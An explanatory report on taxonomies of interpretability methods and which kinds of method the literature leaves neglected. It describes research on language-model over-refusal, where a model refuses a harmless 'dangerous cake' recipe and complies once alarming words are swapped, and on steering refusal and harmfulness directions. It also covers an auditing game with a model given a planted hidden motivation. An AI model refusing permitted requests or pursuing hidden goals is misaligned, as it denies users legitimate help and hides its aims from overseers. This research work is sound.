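# What taxonomies of interpretability research show about neglected methods

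## What is a gap map of interpretability research?

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside AI models and why they give the outputs they do. It has produced many methods, and a fair number of surveys that sort those methods into tables. Some researchers also look for blank cells in the tables, where they suspect there is a method that nobody has designed. A table used this way is a gap map.

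### Weights, activations and outputs

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A single unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The result y is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer gives the output, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text.

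Anyone who has a model's weights can print every number in its calculation, but there can be billions of them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs some ten billion operations to classify one picture. A list of all those operations would be a complete explanation, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

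An interpretability method is a procedure for extracting information about how a model works or why it gave an output. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish two questions that such a method can address. The first is "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", which they compare to following a program as it runs. The second is "What information does the network contain?", which they compare to inspecting the program's data structures. This report calls the first a prediction-level question and the second a representation-level question.

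### The main families of methods

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. In occlusion, a researcher covers one patch of an image at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The result is a "saliency map" of the patches that matter. Because this takes many runs, other methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

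A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's internal states. For example, to test whether a language model encodes grammatical number, the researcher labels sentences as singular or plural, collects the model's activations on them, and trains the probe to predict the labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

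Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They hope each feature will stand for one thing. The training needs no labels, but somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for.

In circuit analysis, a researcher picks a task and traces which parts of the network carry it out, usually by patching. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is", swapping in some of the activations from "the capital of Italy is", and seeing whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The parts that affect the answer form the circuit, and the researcher then has to guess what each one does and test that guess.

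Explanation by example accounts for a prediction by pointing to other data. Influence functions estimate how much a prediction would change if a given training image had been missing, which identifies the images that contributed most to it. A simpler method finds the known example whose activations are most similar to the input's.

All of these are post-hoc methods, meaning that researchers can apply them to a finished model. Built-in interpretability instead comes from changing the model's architecture or training. For instance, a network with a prototype layer has to classify an image by its closeness to a set of learned prototypes, which people can inspect. This approach may reduce performance, since *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that such designs can restrict what a model can express. Post-hoc methods don't change the model, but their explanations come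 from a separate procedure and so may lack faithfulness, meaning that they may not accurately reflect what the model computes.

The boundary between post-hoc and built-in interpretability is not always clear. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives the example of logistic regression, a simple statistical model that most people would call interpretable by design. To read its coefficients as odds, someone still has to do a calculation after training.

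### Taxonomies, cells and two kinds of gap

The prototype layer is both explanation by example and built-in interpretability, so it belongs to two families in a plain list. A taxonomy avoids this problem because it has one or more dimensions and gives each method a value on every one.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods along three dimensions. The first is whether a method is passive or active, the survey's terms for post-hoc and built-in. The second is the type of explanation: examples, attribution, "hidden semantics" (the meaning of internal units or layers) or logical rules. The third is a scale from local, which explains one input's output, through semi-local to global, which explains the model as a whole. (Other taxonomies define local and global differently.) Each combination of values is a cell, which gives 2 × 4 × 3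 = 24 cells. The prototype layer goes into the active, by-example, global cell. Where Zhang and colleagues had no paper to list, they generally printed a dash, and they invite readers to rotate a three-dimensional plot of the same papers and "find the missing parts of interpretability research".

Gap maps are standard practice in the evaluation of social programmes. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) explains how to make one for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Its sample map on homelessness has interventions such as addiction support in the rows, outcomes such as housing stability in the columns, and the relevant studies in the cells. Funders use gap maps to find areas with few or no studies and decide what to commission. The categories must cover the whole field without overlapping,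 the search must be comprehensive, and the work usually takes six months to a year. White and colleagues stress that even then, a map usually shows what evidence exists, not what the studies found. A cell with many studies may still contain only weak ones.

Tables of interpretability methods can be looser than that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of one branch of attribution, states that it selected papers for relevance over complete coverage and that some entries depend on which variant of a method counts as standard. Choosing a different variant could fill a blank cell or create a new one.

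People also use the word "gap" for two different things. One is an empty cell, a combination of values that no known method occupies. The other is an underpopulated value, a single value on one dimension (such as a whole row) with few methods in total. Gilpin and colleagues report a gap of the second kind. They sort methods only by what is being explained, so no combination could be missing, and they find fewer entries for representations than for their other categories.

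Either kind of gap can occur without the other, as a table of 40 methods with two rows and two columns can show. If the top row holds 19 and 19 and the bottom row 1 and 1, the bottom row has very few methods but no cell is empty. If the top row holds 0 and 20 and the bottom row 20 and 0, half the cells are empty, yet every row and column has 20 methods. The response to each kind of gap should also differ. A thin row suggests that researchers have avoided a whole question or a whole kind of data. An empty cell is a more specific lead, but somebody still has to check that the combination is feasible and useful. From here on, a "neglected design" means a feasible and useful kind of method on which little or no work exists.

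### An illustrative grid

Published taxonomies use different dimensions, which makes their gaps hard to compare. The small grid in this section is an illustration for that purpose and does not come from any published survey. It has three dimensions:

- the question, which is about either a representation or a prediction;
- the data that the method needs besides the model itself: none, unlabelled inputs, or labelled examples;
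- the test of the resulting explanations: a computed proxy, a study with people, or a real task.

That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells. A computed proxy is a score that involves no human judgement. In a study with people, participants use the explanations in a simplified exercise. In a real task, somebody uses them for the kind of job they are meant to help with. These three options roughly follow three levels of evaluation that Gilpin and colleagues summarise from an earlier survey. The type of test is a separate dimension because a good result on one type does not imply a good result on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people are different quantities, and that none can be assumed to cover the others.

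A user might compute a saliency map from gradients to find out why a network labelled a photograph as a junco, a small bird. This is a question about a prediction. The method needs the photograph but no label for it, and even a single input counts as unlabelled data in the grid. Researchers can test the map by running the slow occlusion procedure on the same photograph and measuring how well the two agree. The map therefore goes under "prediction", "unlabelled" and "computed proxy".

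The probe for grammatical number has a different position on two of the three dimensions. It concerns a representation (what the activations encode), and it requires labelled sentences. Researchers usually test its accuracy on held-out examples, which is again a computed proxy.

Synthesising an input that excites a neuron requires no data. The procedure starts with a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce noise that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that keep the image looking natural. If the constraint is itself a model trained on photographs, the method depends on data after all and arguably belongs under unlabelled data. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the aim as generating examples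 of what a network, or part of one, responds to.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested such images on people. Participants saw images synthesised for one feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places, and then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This puts the method under "representation", "none" (it needs no data) and "study with people". When participants instead saw real photographs that excite the feature map, they scored 92% and answered faster. That method belongs one row down, because finding the photographs takes a stock of unlabelled images.

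A sparse autoencoder also concerns representations, and it learns from activations on unlabelled text or images. One common test, a computed proxy, replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measures how much the model's performance drops. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

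A newer, related method occupies more than one cell of the map. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The quality of the rebuilt activation is a computed proxy. Anthropic also tested the system in an auditing game, in which an investigator looks for a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. Here the flaw was a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Without access to the training data that had implanted the motivation, auditors uncovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in under 3% without the tool. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of the problem, so classifying it as a "real task" is generous.

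| Question | Data needed | Computed proxy | Study with people | Real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | None | – | Synthesised image | – |
| Representation | Unlabelled | Sparse autoencoder; natural language autoencoder | Photographs that excite a feature map | Natural language autoencoder |
| Representation | Labelled | Probe | – | – |
| Prediction | None | – | – | – |
| Prediction | Unlabelled | Saliency map from gradients | – | – |
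| Prediction | Labelled | – | – | – |

Twelve cells are blank, mostly because the map includes so few methods. Adding influence functions, for example, which use labelled training data to explain a prediction, would start to fill the bottom row. The blanks also differ in what it would take to fill them. A method's design determines the question it answers and the data it needs, but researchers choose the test afterwards. A new experiment on an existing method may therefore be enough to replace a dash under "real task".

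### Why look for what is missing?

The case for reading tables this way draws partly on biology, where taxonomies prompt questions about missing species. Søgaard (2021) draws the parallel in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* and says that in engineering, taxonomies help in "identifying unconsidered options". In the same paper, Søgaard examines ten taxonomies of interpretability methods, finds every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent, and proposes a replacement. Of six methods that more than one survey had classified, four were placed in conflicting categories.

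Søgaard still thinks the exercise generates good research questions, and gives their general form. If every method in one class has a property that no method in another class has, is that necessary, or could somebody design a method in the second class that has it? This question applies to the grid's row for predictions without data. Perhaps any explanation of an output has to start from an actual input, or perhaps nobody has yet found a way to do without one.

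## Which combinations do the published tables leave empty?

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest case because it prints all 24 cells of its taxonomy, including the blank ones. Fourteen cells list at least one paper, nine contain a dash, and one contains a note that no explicit methods exist.

### The ten blanks in one survey

This simplified version of the table gives the number of papers in each cell:

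| Kind of method | Type of explanation | Local | Semi-local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Rules | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Post-hoc | Hidden semantics | "No explicit methods" | – | 10 |
| Post-hoc | Attribution | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Post-hoc | Examples | 2 | – | – |
| Built-in | Rules | – | 1 | 1 |
| Built-in | Hidden semantics | – | – | 1 |
| Built-in | Attribution | 2 | – | 1 |
| Built-in | Examples | – | – | 2 |

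A few entries show how the sorting works. Anchors, a post-hoc method, finds an if-then rule that holds for a group of similar inputs, so it counts as a semi-local rule. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction such as "zebra" is to a concept such as stripes for the model in general, so it counts as global attribution. Tree regularisation, a built-in method, adds a training penalty that pushes a network towards behaviour a small decision tree can imitate, and its explanation is a global rule.

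Going by the definitions of the dimensions, methods in the ten blank cells would do the following:

- Post-hoc, hidden semantics, local: say what a hidden unit of a finished model stands for on one input.
- Post-hoc, hidden semantics, semi-local: do the same for a group of similar inputs.
- Post-hoc, examples, semi-local: account for the predictions on a group of inputs by pointing to known examples.
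- Post-hoc, examples, global: sum up a whole finished model in a set of examples.
- Built-in, rules, local: train a network so that a simple rule explains each single prediction.
- Built-in, hidden semantics, local: train a network so that its units are readable on one input at a time.
- Built-in, hidden semantics, semi-local: do the same for groups of inputs.
- Built-in, attribution, semi-local: train a network so that one set of importance scores serves a group of inputs.
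- Built-in, examples, local: train a network to justify each single prediction by known cases.
- Built-in, examples, semi-local: do the same for groups of inputs.

Five of the ten blanks are semi-local, and eight concern hidden semantics or examples. Some look less empty on a closer reading. Zhang and colleagues say that many attribution methods would fit the cell with the note if applied to a hidden neuron instead of the output. They also cite a general method for choosing representative examples for a whole model. It would suit the post-hoc global cell, but they restrict that part of the survey to work on deep networks.

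Two more empty cells depend on where one paper is placed. ProtoPNet, a network with a prototype layer, appears only in the built-in global cell. But for a particular image, it can also show which prototypes match which parts, which sounds like a local explanation. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* lists ProtoPNet as both local and semi-local. By that classification, the last two cells in the list above were already filled in 2020. Zhang and colleagues allowed multiple entries for a method, since they put one attribution method in all three columns.

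In their conclusion, they ask for more work on built-in methods, which they call underexplored, but they don't argue for each of the ten cells separately. The table supports them, with eight papers in the built-in half and about 50 in the post-hoc half. This gap is a category with few papers rather than an empty cell, and they add that more and more recent work was already filling it.

They also recommend bringing in richer domain knowledge. They find the vocabulary of current explanations very simple: patches of an image, the words of a text, or short recurring patterns in a genetic sequence. They expect terms closer to the task to make explanations more informative. None of the three dimensions records vocabulary, so looking for dashes would not have revealed this gap.

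### Sorting by the part of the network

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. It leaves out attribution to inputs, the fullest cell in the table above. It sorts methods by the part of the network they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations) and by whether they are built-in or post-hoc. Each of the eight resulting cells contains at least one method.

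Two of the eight are nevertheless close to empty. The only entry for built-in methods that explain weights, and for those that explain neurons, is continual learning, which trains a network on new tasks without it forgetting the old ones. Some versions let particular weights specialise in particular tasks, and others add new neurons when a new task arrives. Either way, a researcher could describe a weight or a neuron by the task it serves. But Räuker and colleagues say that research on these techniques has not aimed at better interpretation, and they suggest that future work should.

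Räuker and colleagues also know of no work devoted to how methods interact, a gap that a table of single methods can't show. Almost any built-in method could be combined with almost any post-hoc one, but most studies examine one method at a time. Excluding the study of attention, which they count as both kinds, they describe seven built-in families and ten post-hoc ones, which makes 70 possible pairs. A few pairs have shown promise. For example, feature synthesis gives better results on classifiers that have had adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs designed to fool it. Networks with few connections, combined with post-hoc analysis of their neurons, have also helped people edit a model. Not all 70 pairs are good ideas, though, and the case for combining methods rests on a handful of such results.

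In their survey, Räuker and colleagues also ask for methods that can uncover failures nobody thought to look for, and for benchmarks with deliberately planted flaws for researchers to find.

### Sorting by what an experimenter changes

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the field around experiments. A mediator is an internal unit that lies on the causal path from input to output, and on which an experimenter can intervene. In the earlier patching example about the capitals of France and Italy, the mediator is the part of the model whose activations the researcher swaps. The usual measure of its importance is the indirect effect:

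IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the mediator, z₁ is its normal value and z₂ is the value the experimenter forces on it. The function m measures something about the output, such as the probability of "Paris". If that probability were 0.9 with z₁ and 0.2 with z₂, the indirect effect would be 0.7.

The coarsest mediator is the output of a whole layer. Finer ones include single neurons, sets of neurons, and attention heads, which move information between the words of a text. A mediator can also be a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

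The number of candidates affects how researchers search, which is the survey's other dimension. They can test every neuron or attention head in turn, but there are infinitely many directions, so they have to train something, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to find the relevant ones.

Mueller and colleagues name several mediators that researchers have neglected and explain why. One is the set of neurons. The number of possible sets doubles with each added neuron, so 50 neurons already give about 10¹⁵ sets, too many to test. Even testing them all would not help much with interpretation, because the concepts in a network need not line up with single neurons or groups of them.

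Another gap is features that need more than one direction to represent. Language models can represent the days of the week as a circle, with seven directions in a two-dimensional plane. Most causal work looks for one direction per concept, which can't easily capture a circle. Mueller and colleagues attribute this gap to the field's focus on linear methods, and suspect that models contain more complicated features that this focus has kept researchers from finding. The circle is good evidence that multidimensional features exist, but we can still only guess how many others there are.

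They also propose looking for subgraphs that span several layers, such as all the parts of a language model that handle syntax. If the syntax subgraph played little role when the model answers questions, that would strongly suggest the model relies on superficial cues instead of parsing the sentence. Researchers can trace such subgraphs by hand, but no automatic method can search all of them at scale. In related work, several groups have clustered units that behave alike, but few have then switched off a whole cluster to see whether it has a function of its own.

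Software may add to the neglect. Mueller and colleagues observe that TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, has built-in support for interventions on layers and neurons, which tends to steer people towards those mediators.

Their more ambitious suggestion is to build models from components that people can read. One option is to train a model so that its features line up with its neurons, which would remove the need to search for directions. The model would probably have to be much larger or perform worse, because each neuron could encode fewer features.

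### Two maps of vision research

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*, cover methods for finding out what image-recognition networks have learned. They describe each method by six factors:

- whether it is post-hoc or built-in;
- whether it treats each class of image separately;
- whether its results correspond to concepts that people recognise;
- whether it needs annotations beyond the ordinary class labels;
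- how much of the network it covers;
- what kind of picture it produces.

They conclude that researchers have studied only a very small share of the factors and their combinations. This is partly because there are far more combinations than methods. Five factors have two values each and a sixth has five, which gives 2⁵ × 5 = 160 cells. Their table has 33 methods, five of which produce two kinds of picture, so it could fill at most 38 cells. At least three quarters of the cells would be blank whatever researchers had chosen to work on.

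Only two of the 11 built-in methods give results that correspond to recognisable concepts. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas link this to a lack of extra annotations, because they classify all 11 as working without them, though by their own account one needs additional sets of example images. They also find no built-in method that synthesises images, and they suggest filling this gap by generating an image that matches a network's learned prototype as closely as possible. The image could show the general pattern behind the prototype, whereas existing methods show only patches of real photographs.

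*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* classifies methods on four dimensions: the purpose of the method, the object it explains, the form of the explanation and the technique. A method can carry several tags on the same dimension, so the dimensions don't form a grid of mutually exclusive cells that could be empty. According to the survey, the first three dimensions also largely determine which techniques are feasible, so the four aren't independent.

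The survey still reports areas that have received little attention. A recognition model consists of a backbone f, which turns an image x into features, and a head g, which turns the features into a label: ŷ = g(f(x)). Most research concerns the features and the head. Work on the backbone is at an early stage and mainly deals with its top layers. Most toolkits for comparing methods also concentrate on one kind of explanation, which highlights regions of an image.

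### Deriving designs from premises

The maps so far all start from papers that exist. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from a description of the user, who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited capacity to reason. For such a user, they hold that an interpretable model has to satisfy three premises:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
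- Fixing the concepts fixes the output, so nothing else affects it.
- The model combines concepts in ways that the user can follow.

If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the answer. A rule with a thousand conditions would violate the third premise even if each condition were clear.

Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a mathematical condition. For agreement on concepts, let c(z) be the model's score for a concept such as size when it looks at an object z. Let g be any change that raises the user's own score, such as enlarging the object. The condition is that the model's score must rise too:

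c(g·z) > c(z)

Only the direction matters, not the amount. A designer can enforce a condition like this with a training penalty, which makes the model more likely to satisfy it, or through the architecture, which guarantees it. Three conditions and two ways to enforce them give six possible designs, regardless of what anyone has published.

Barbiero and colleagues then compare the list with more than 50 existing methods. Designers know how to build the second and third conditions into an architecture, but nobody has done so for the first. Users of linear models and decision trees have to assume that the inputs mean what they think they mean. Concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of human-named concepts and then compute the output from those, learn the meanings from labelled examples through a training penalty. In some prototype-based models, the meanings can be repaired after training.

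An experiment with the colour red shows why agreement can't be assumed. Barbiero and colleagues made a series of increasingly red copies of one handwritten digit and tested whether three models that handle both images and text could rank them. All three got many comparisons wrong, and two sometimes changed their answer when the same two pictures were swapped. For the model with the most errors, the researchers then prepared reference images sorted by redness and matched each test image to the nearest one. This produced a perfect ranking without retraining, but it required knowing the correct order in advance, which is easy for redness and much harder for a concept like "toxic".

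The other gap they report concerns concept bottlenecks. A short list of concepts rarely contains everything a model needs for accurate predictions, so designers often add a side channel, called a residual, for the remaining information. The model may then ignore the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues want "consistency", meaning that changing a concept should affect the full model the same way it affects the concept-only version. They call consistency the least explored property in their comparison.

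They tested it on small language models with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect it had in a plain bottleneck. Their design kept about twice as much of the effect as the unrestricted one and predicted text better than the other interpretable models. So at least one design from their list is feasible at this small scale.

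A derived gap usefully specifies what the missing method must do, but it depends on the premises, and Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether theirs are complete. They compare changing their premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different geometry. The premises also affect how existing work compares. Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis fail all three conditions because they study a finished model and place no restrictions on it. Failing these conditions gives a designer little information about whether the methods are useful.

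### Where the maps agree

| Map | Sorts methods by | Reported gaps | Where the gaps lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Post-hoc or built-in; type of explanation; scope | Built-in methods; richer domain vocabulary | A thin half of the table; outside its dimensions |
| Räuker and colleagues | Part of the network; built-in or post-hoc | Continual learning used for interpretation; combinations of methods | Cells that look full; pairs of methods |
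| Mueller and colleagues | Mediator; way of searching | Non-linear and multi-dimensional features; regions across layers | Thin or missing types of mediator |
| Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas | Six factors | Built-in methods with recognisable concepts; some kinds of picture | Thin or empty combinations |
| *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* | Four sets of tags | Explanations of the backbone; toolkits beyond highlighted regions | Thin areas, with no exclusive cells |
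| Barbiero and colleagues | Conditions derived from premises, and how designers enforce them | Agreement on concepts built into the architecture; consistency | A design that no existing method uses; a thin property |

The papers agree most widely that few built-in methods give a network's internal parts a meaning people can recognise. Zhang and colleagues found one paper on built-in hidden semantics, and Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas found two such methods out of 11. Räuker and colleagues found techniques that might serve this purpose, though researchers had developed them for another. Mueller and colleagues propose readable components, and Barbiero and colleagues find no architecture that guarantees agreement on concepts.

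This is narrower than the original complaint that built-in methods as a whole are scarce. Barbiero and colleagues list nearly 30 of them, so by 2026 they were no longer few in number. The five findings aren't fully independent. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas discuss the survey by Zhang and colleagues and keep its division into post-hoc and built-in methods, and Mueller and colleagues cite Räuker and colleagues. The derivation from premises is the most independent line of evidence, so its agreement with the others is more informative.

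Three taxonomies also suggest that methods explain too little of the network at a time. All 11 built-in methods in *FICNN* make only part of the network interpretable. Work on the backbone of vision models rarely examines layers below the top ones, and Mueller and colleagues call for work on regions that span several layers.

The other five taxonomies don't single out any of the ten blank cells in Zhang and colleagues' table. Five of those cells are semi-local, and only the visual recognition survey has a semi-local category. It defines the term by shared concepts or classes and puts TCAV there instead of under global methods. It also describes explaining a class of images as the most common case in the field.

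## Are questions about representations studied less than questions about predictions?

The 2020 table by Zhang and colleagues has 28 entries for attribution and 11 for hidden semantics. This is weak evidence that researchers would rather study why a model gave an output than what its internal states encode, because the table reflects one survey's selection of papers. In larger counts of the literature, the results differ depending on whose papers are included.

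### Two questions about one refusal

One prediction-level question is which words in a request cause a language model to refuse it. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that refused to give a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavour". They used gradients to score each word, and "dangerous" and "explode" scored much higher than the harmless context. When they replaced the two words with "bold" and "burst", the model complied.

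How the model encodes harmfulness is a representation-level question about the same refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this question using activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. At each position, they formed one cluster from the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another from those for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

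The wrongly refused requests were closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the refused cluster at the end of the prompt. The model's activations can therefore indicate that a request is harmless just before the model refuses it.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible reading, that the second position may also encode harmfulness and the model gets some requests wrong. To test this, they extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They added each direction to the activations for harmless requests, a technique called steering, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the two directions do different things.

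Answering one of the two questions need not answer the other. The word scores for the cake request don't show whether the model's activations marked it as harmful, and the clusters don't show which words mattered. A toy model makes the reason clear. Suppose its internal state consists of two numbers, h₁ for harmfulness and h₂ for alarming vocabulary, and it follows this rule:

refuse if h₂ > 0; otherwise answer

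A probe could read harmfulness perfectly from h₁, but the model doesn't use that information, so changing h₁ would never change the output. In contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that steering real models with the harmfulness direction also made them refuse harmless requests, so the information does have some effect on refusal in those models.

### Gilpin and colleagues' three classes

In 2018, Gilpin and colleagues sorted methods for explaining deep networks into three classes. The first class covers prediction-level questions, which they call questions about processing, and has four entries: simple proxy models that imitate the network, decision trees, saliency maps and automatic rule extraction. The second class explains representations and has three entries: the roles of layers, neurons and vectors (the directions discussed in the previous section). The third class has four entries and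 covers networks designed to produce explanations, for example by generating a sentence that justifies each answer.

According to the survey, the first and third classes are "much more populated" than the second. The table hardly supports this, as it lists four, three and four entries for the three classes. Each entry is also a family of methods, so a family with hundreds of papers counts the same as one with two. Two entries in the third class are also debatable. "Human evaluation" is a kind of test, and "disentangled representations" are internal states in which each dimension stands for one meaningful factor. Dropping human evaluation and moving disentangled representations to the second class, which covers representations, would give four, four and two.

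Gilpin and colleagues believe representations received less attention because explanations of them are hard to evaluate. User studies are not always appropriate, and it is difficult to show that adding or removing a representation changes performance. Occlusion is a more obvious check for a saliency map.

The survey describes a workable test for concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activation space that correspond to human concepts. Researchers printed the class name on each training image, made this caption more reliable for some networks than for others, and checked whether the caption's vector was active only in the networks that depended on it. Such tests take more work because they require training networks specifically for them. That may have discouraged researchers, but the survey has no data on why they chose their topics.

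### Two thousand papers about language models

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, counted papers instead of families of methods. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for work on interpreting models that process language, and filtered titles and abstracts by keyword, which left 14,676 papers. They then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to classify from the title and abstract whether each paper was relevant and what kind of method it used. They ran the model three times per paper and took the majority answer.

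This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024. About three quarters came from language research and the rest of computer science, and the others from fields such as medicine, neuroscience and economics. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand. Of the papers that the model had kept, 96% were relevant. The researcher's and the model's labels matched in 92% of cases for the type of method and 93% for what it explained. They matched less often, in 81% of cases, for whether an explanation was local or global, mostly because the model output "unknown" when an expert could have worked it out.

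Calderon and Reichart define a mechanism as a process that relates two states of a system, and they distinguish four types. For the cake request, these would lead to the following questions:

- Input to output: which words led to the refusal?
- Concept to output: does a general property of requests, such as violent vocabulary, make refusal more likely?
- Input to internal: do the activations encode the request as harmful?
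- Internal to internal: which components turn a signal about harm into a signal to refuse?

The first two questions are prediction-level and the third is representation-level. The fourth is about the steps in between, but it belongs with the third when counting, because both require looking inside the model.

About two thirds of the papers in language research explain how inputs lead to outputs. The types of method show a similar imbalance, both there and in other fields:

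| Type of method | Language research | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP | 37% | 48% |
| Explanations that the model writes itself | 15% | 15% |
| Probing and clustering | 14% | 16% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11% | 2% |
| Other or unknown | 23% | 19% |

In fields other than language research, 9% of papers explain how a model represents its inputs, and internal-to-internal questions are five times as common in language research as in those fields. The clustering figure for the other fields overstates how much they study representations because it includes ordinary topic modelling, which sorts texts by subject. LIME and SHAP are popular attribution tools that fit a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single input. Mechanistic interpretability here covers work on what internal components do, including circuit analysis and sparse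 autoencoders.

Calderon and Reichart give two reasons for the difference. People who use models without developing them care less about the internals, and they choose methods with convenient software, such as LIME and SHAP. Neuroscientists do care about the internals, because they want to compare a model's representations with brain activity, and probing accounts for 64% of the papers in their field. In healthcare, two thirds of the papers explain individual cases, which is what patients and clinicians need. Some of the imbalance therefore reflects what people want to know, and not all of it is neglect.

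The balance has also changed over time. A decade ago, many papers in language research tried to explain word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model. This representation-level question has since become less popular. Attribution has declined too, from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, but explanations written by the models themselves, which also concern outputs, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Outside language research, they make up nearly half of the 2023–24 papers that use large language models. Calderon and Reichart worry about this rapid adoption because it is still unclear how faithful such explanations are.

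The search may have missed some work on representations. Its keywords included "explanation", "black box" and "user trust", but not "probing" or "representation". A paper on what a model encodes about grammar could easily use none of the keywords in its abstract.

### Studies of grammar

Calderon and Reichart's count of 168 papers on probing in all of language research is probably too low. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) covers 337 studies, published up to July 2025, of what transformers, the dominant design for language models, have learned about syntax. Of these, 147 used probes, and syntax is only one topic among many. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the grammar review covers an extra year and includes papers that combine probing with other methods.

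Graichen and colleagues divide the studies into three groups. Behavioural studies examine only outputs, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to "Many girls insulted themselves" than to "Many girls insulted herself". Probing studies read grammatical properties from activations. Mechanistic studies examine the model's components or training, sometimes using the other two approaches as well. The groups have had fairly even shares over the years, so most of the studies examine the model's internals. Mechanistic studies alone account for 140 papers, or 42%. The topic helps explain this focus on internals, because asking what a model has learned about syntax is already close to asking about its representations.

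The review codes the 140 mechanistic papers on four dimensions:

- whether researchers only observe the model or also intervene on it;
- whether they study it before, during or after training;
- whether they look at large-scale representations or small units such as neurons;
- which specific methods they use.

Post-hoc analysis at a global level is by far the most common approach. "Global" here refers to the part of the model under study, whereas in the table by Zhang and colleagues it refers to the range of inputs. The 140 papers use more than 80 methods.

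Interventions are scarcer, appearing in 19% of the reviewed studies. The other 81% only observe, so they can't rule out a case like the toy model above. The review's results illustrate the problem. About 85% of the probing studies recovered syntactic information, with no substantial differences between grammatical phenomena. But the models' behaviour did differ between phenomena. On a standard English test, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, such as between subject and verb, but below 75% for most phenomena that also depend on meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. If probes measured what models use, they should also do worse on the harder phenomena. Publication bias may hide some failures, but Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably show that a model uses the information.

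Researchers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. After an influential critique of probing in 2022, the number of probing studies on BERT-like models, which read a whole sentence at once, fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023. A gap map would show only that there were fewer studies, although researchers had good reasons to stop doing them.

### Machine-learning conferences and practitioners

Recent machine-learning papers study questions about representations more often than questions about predictions. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers on explaining models from the 2023 and 2024 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Of these, 31% concerned concept-based explanations (including sparse autoencoders), 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, and 18% concerned feature attribution. A paper could count towards more than one topic.

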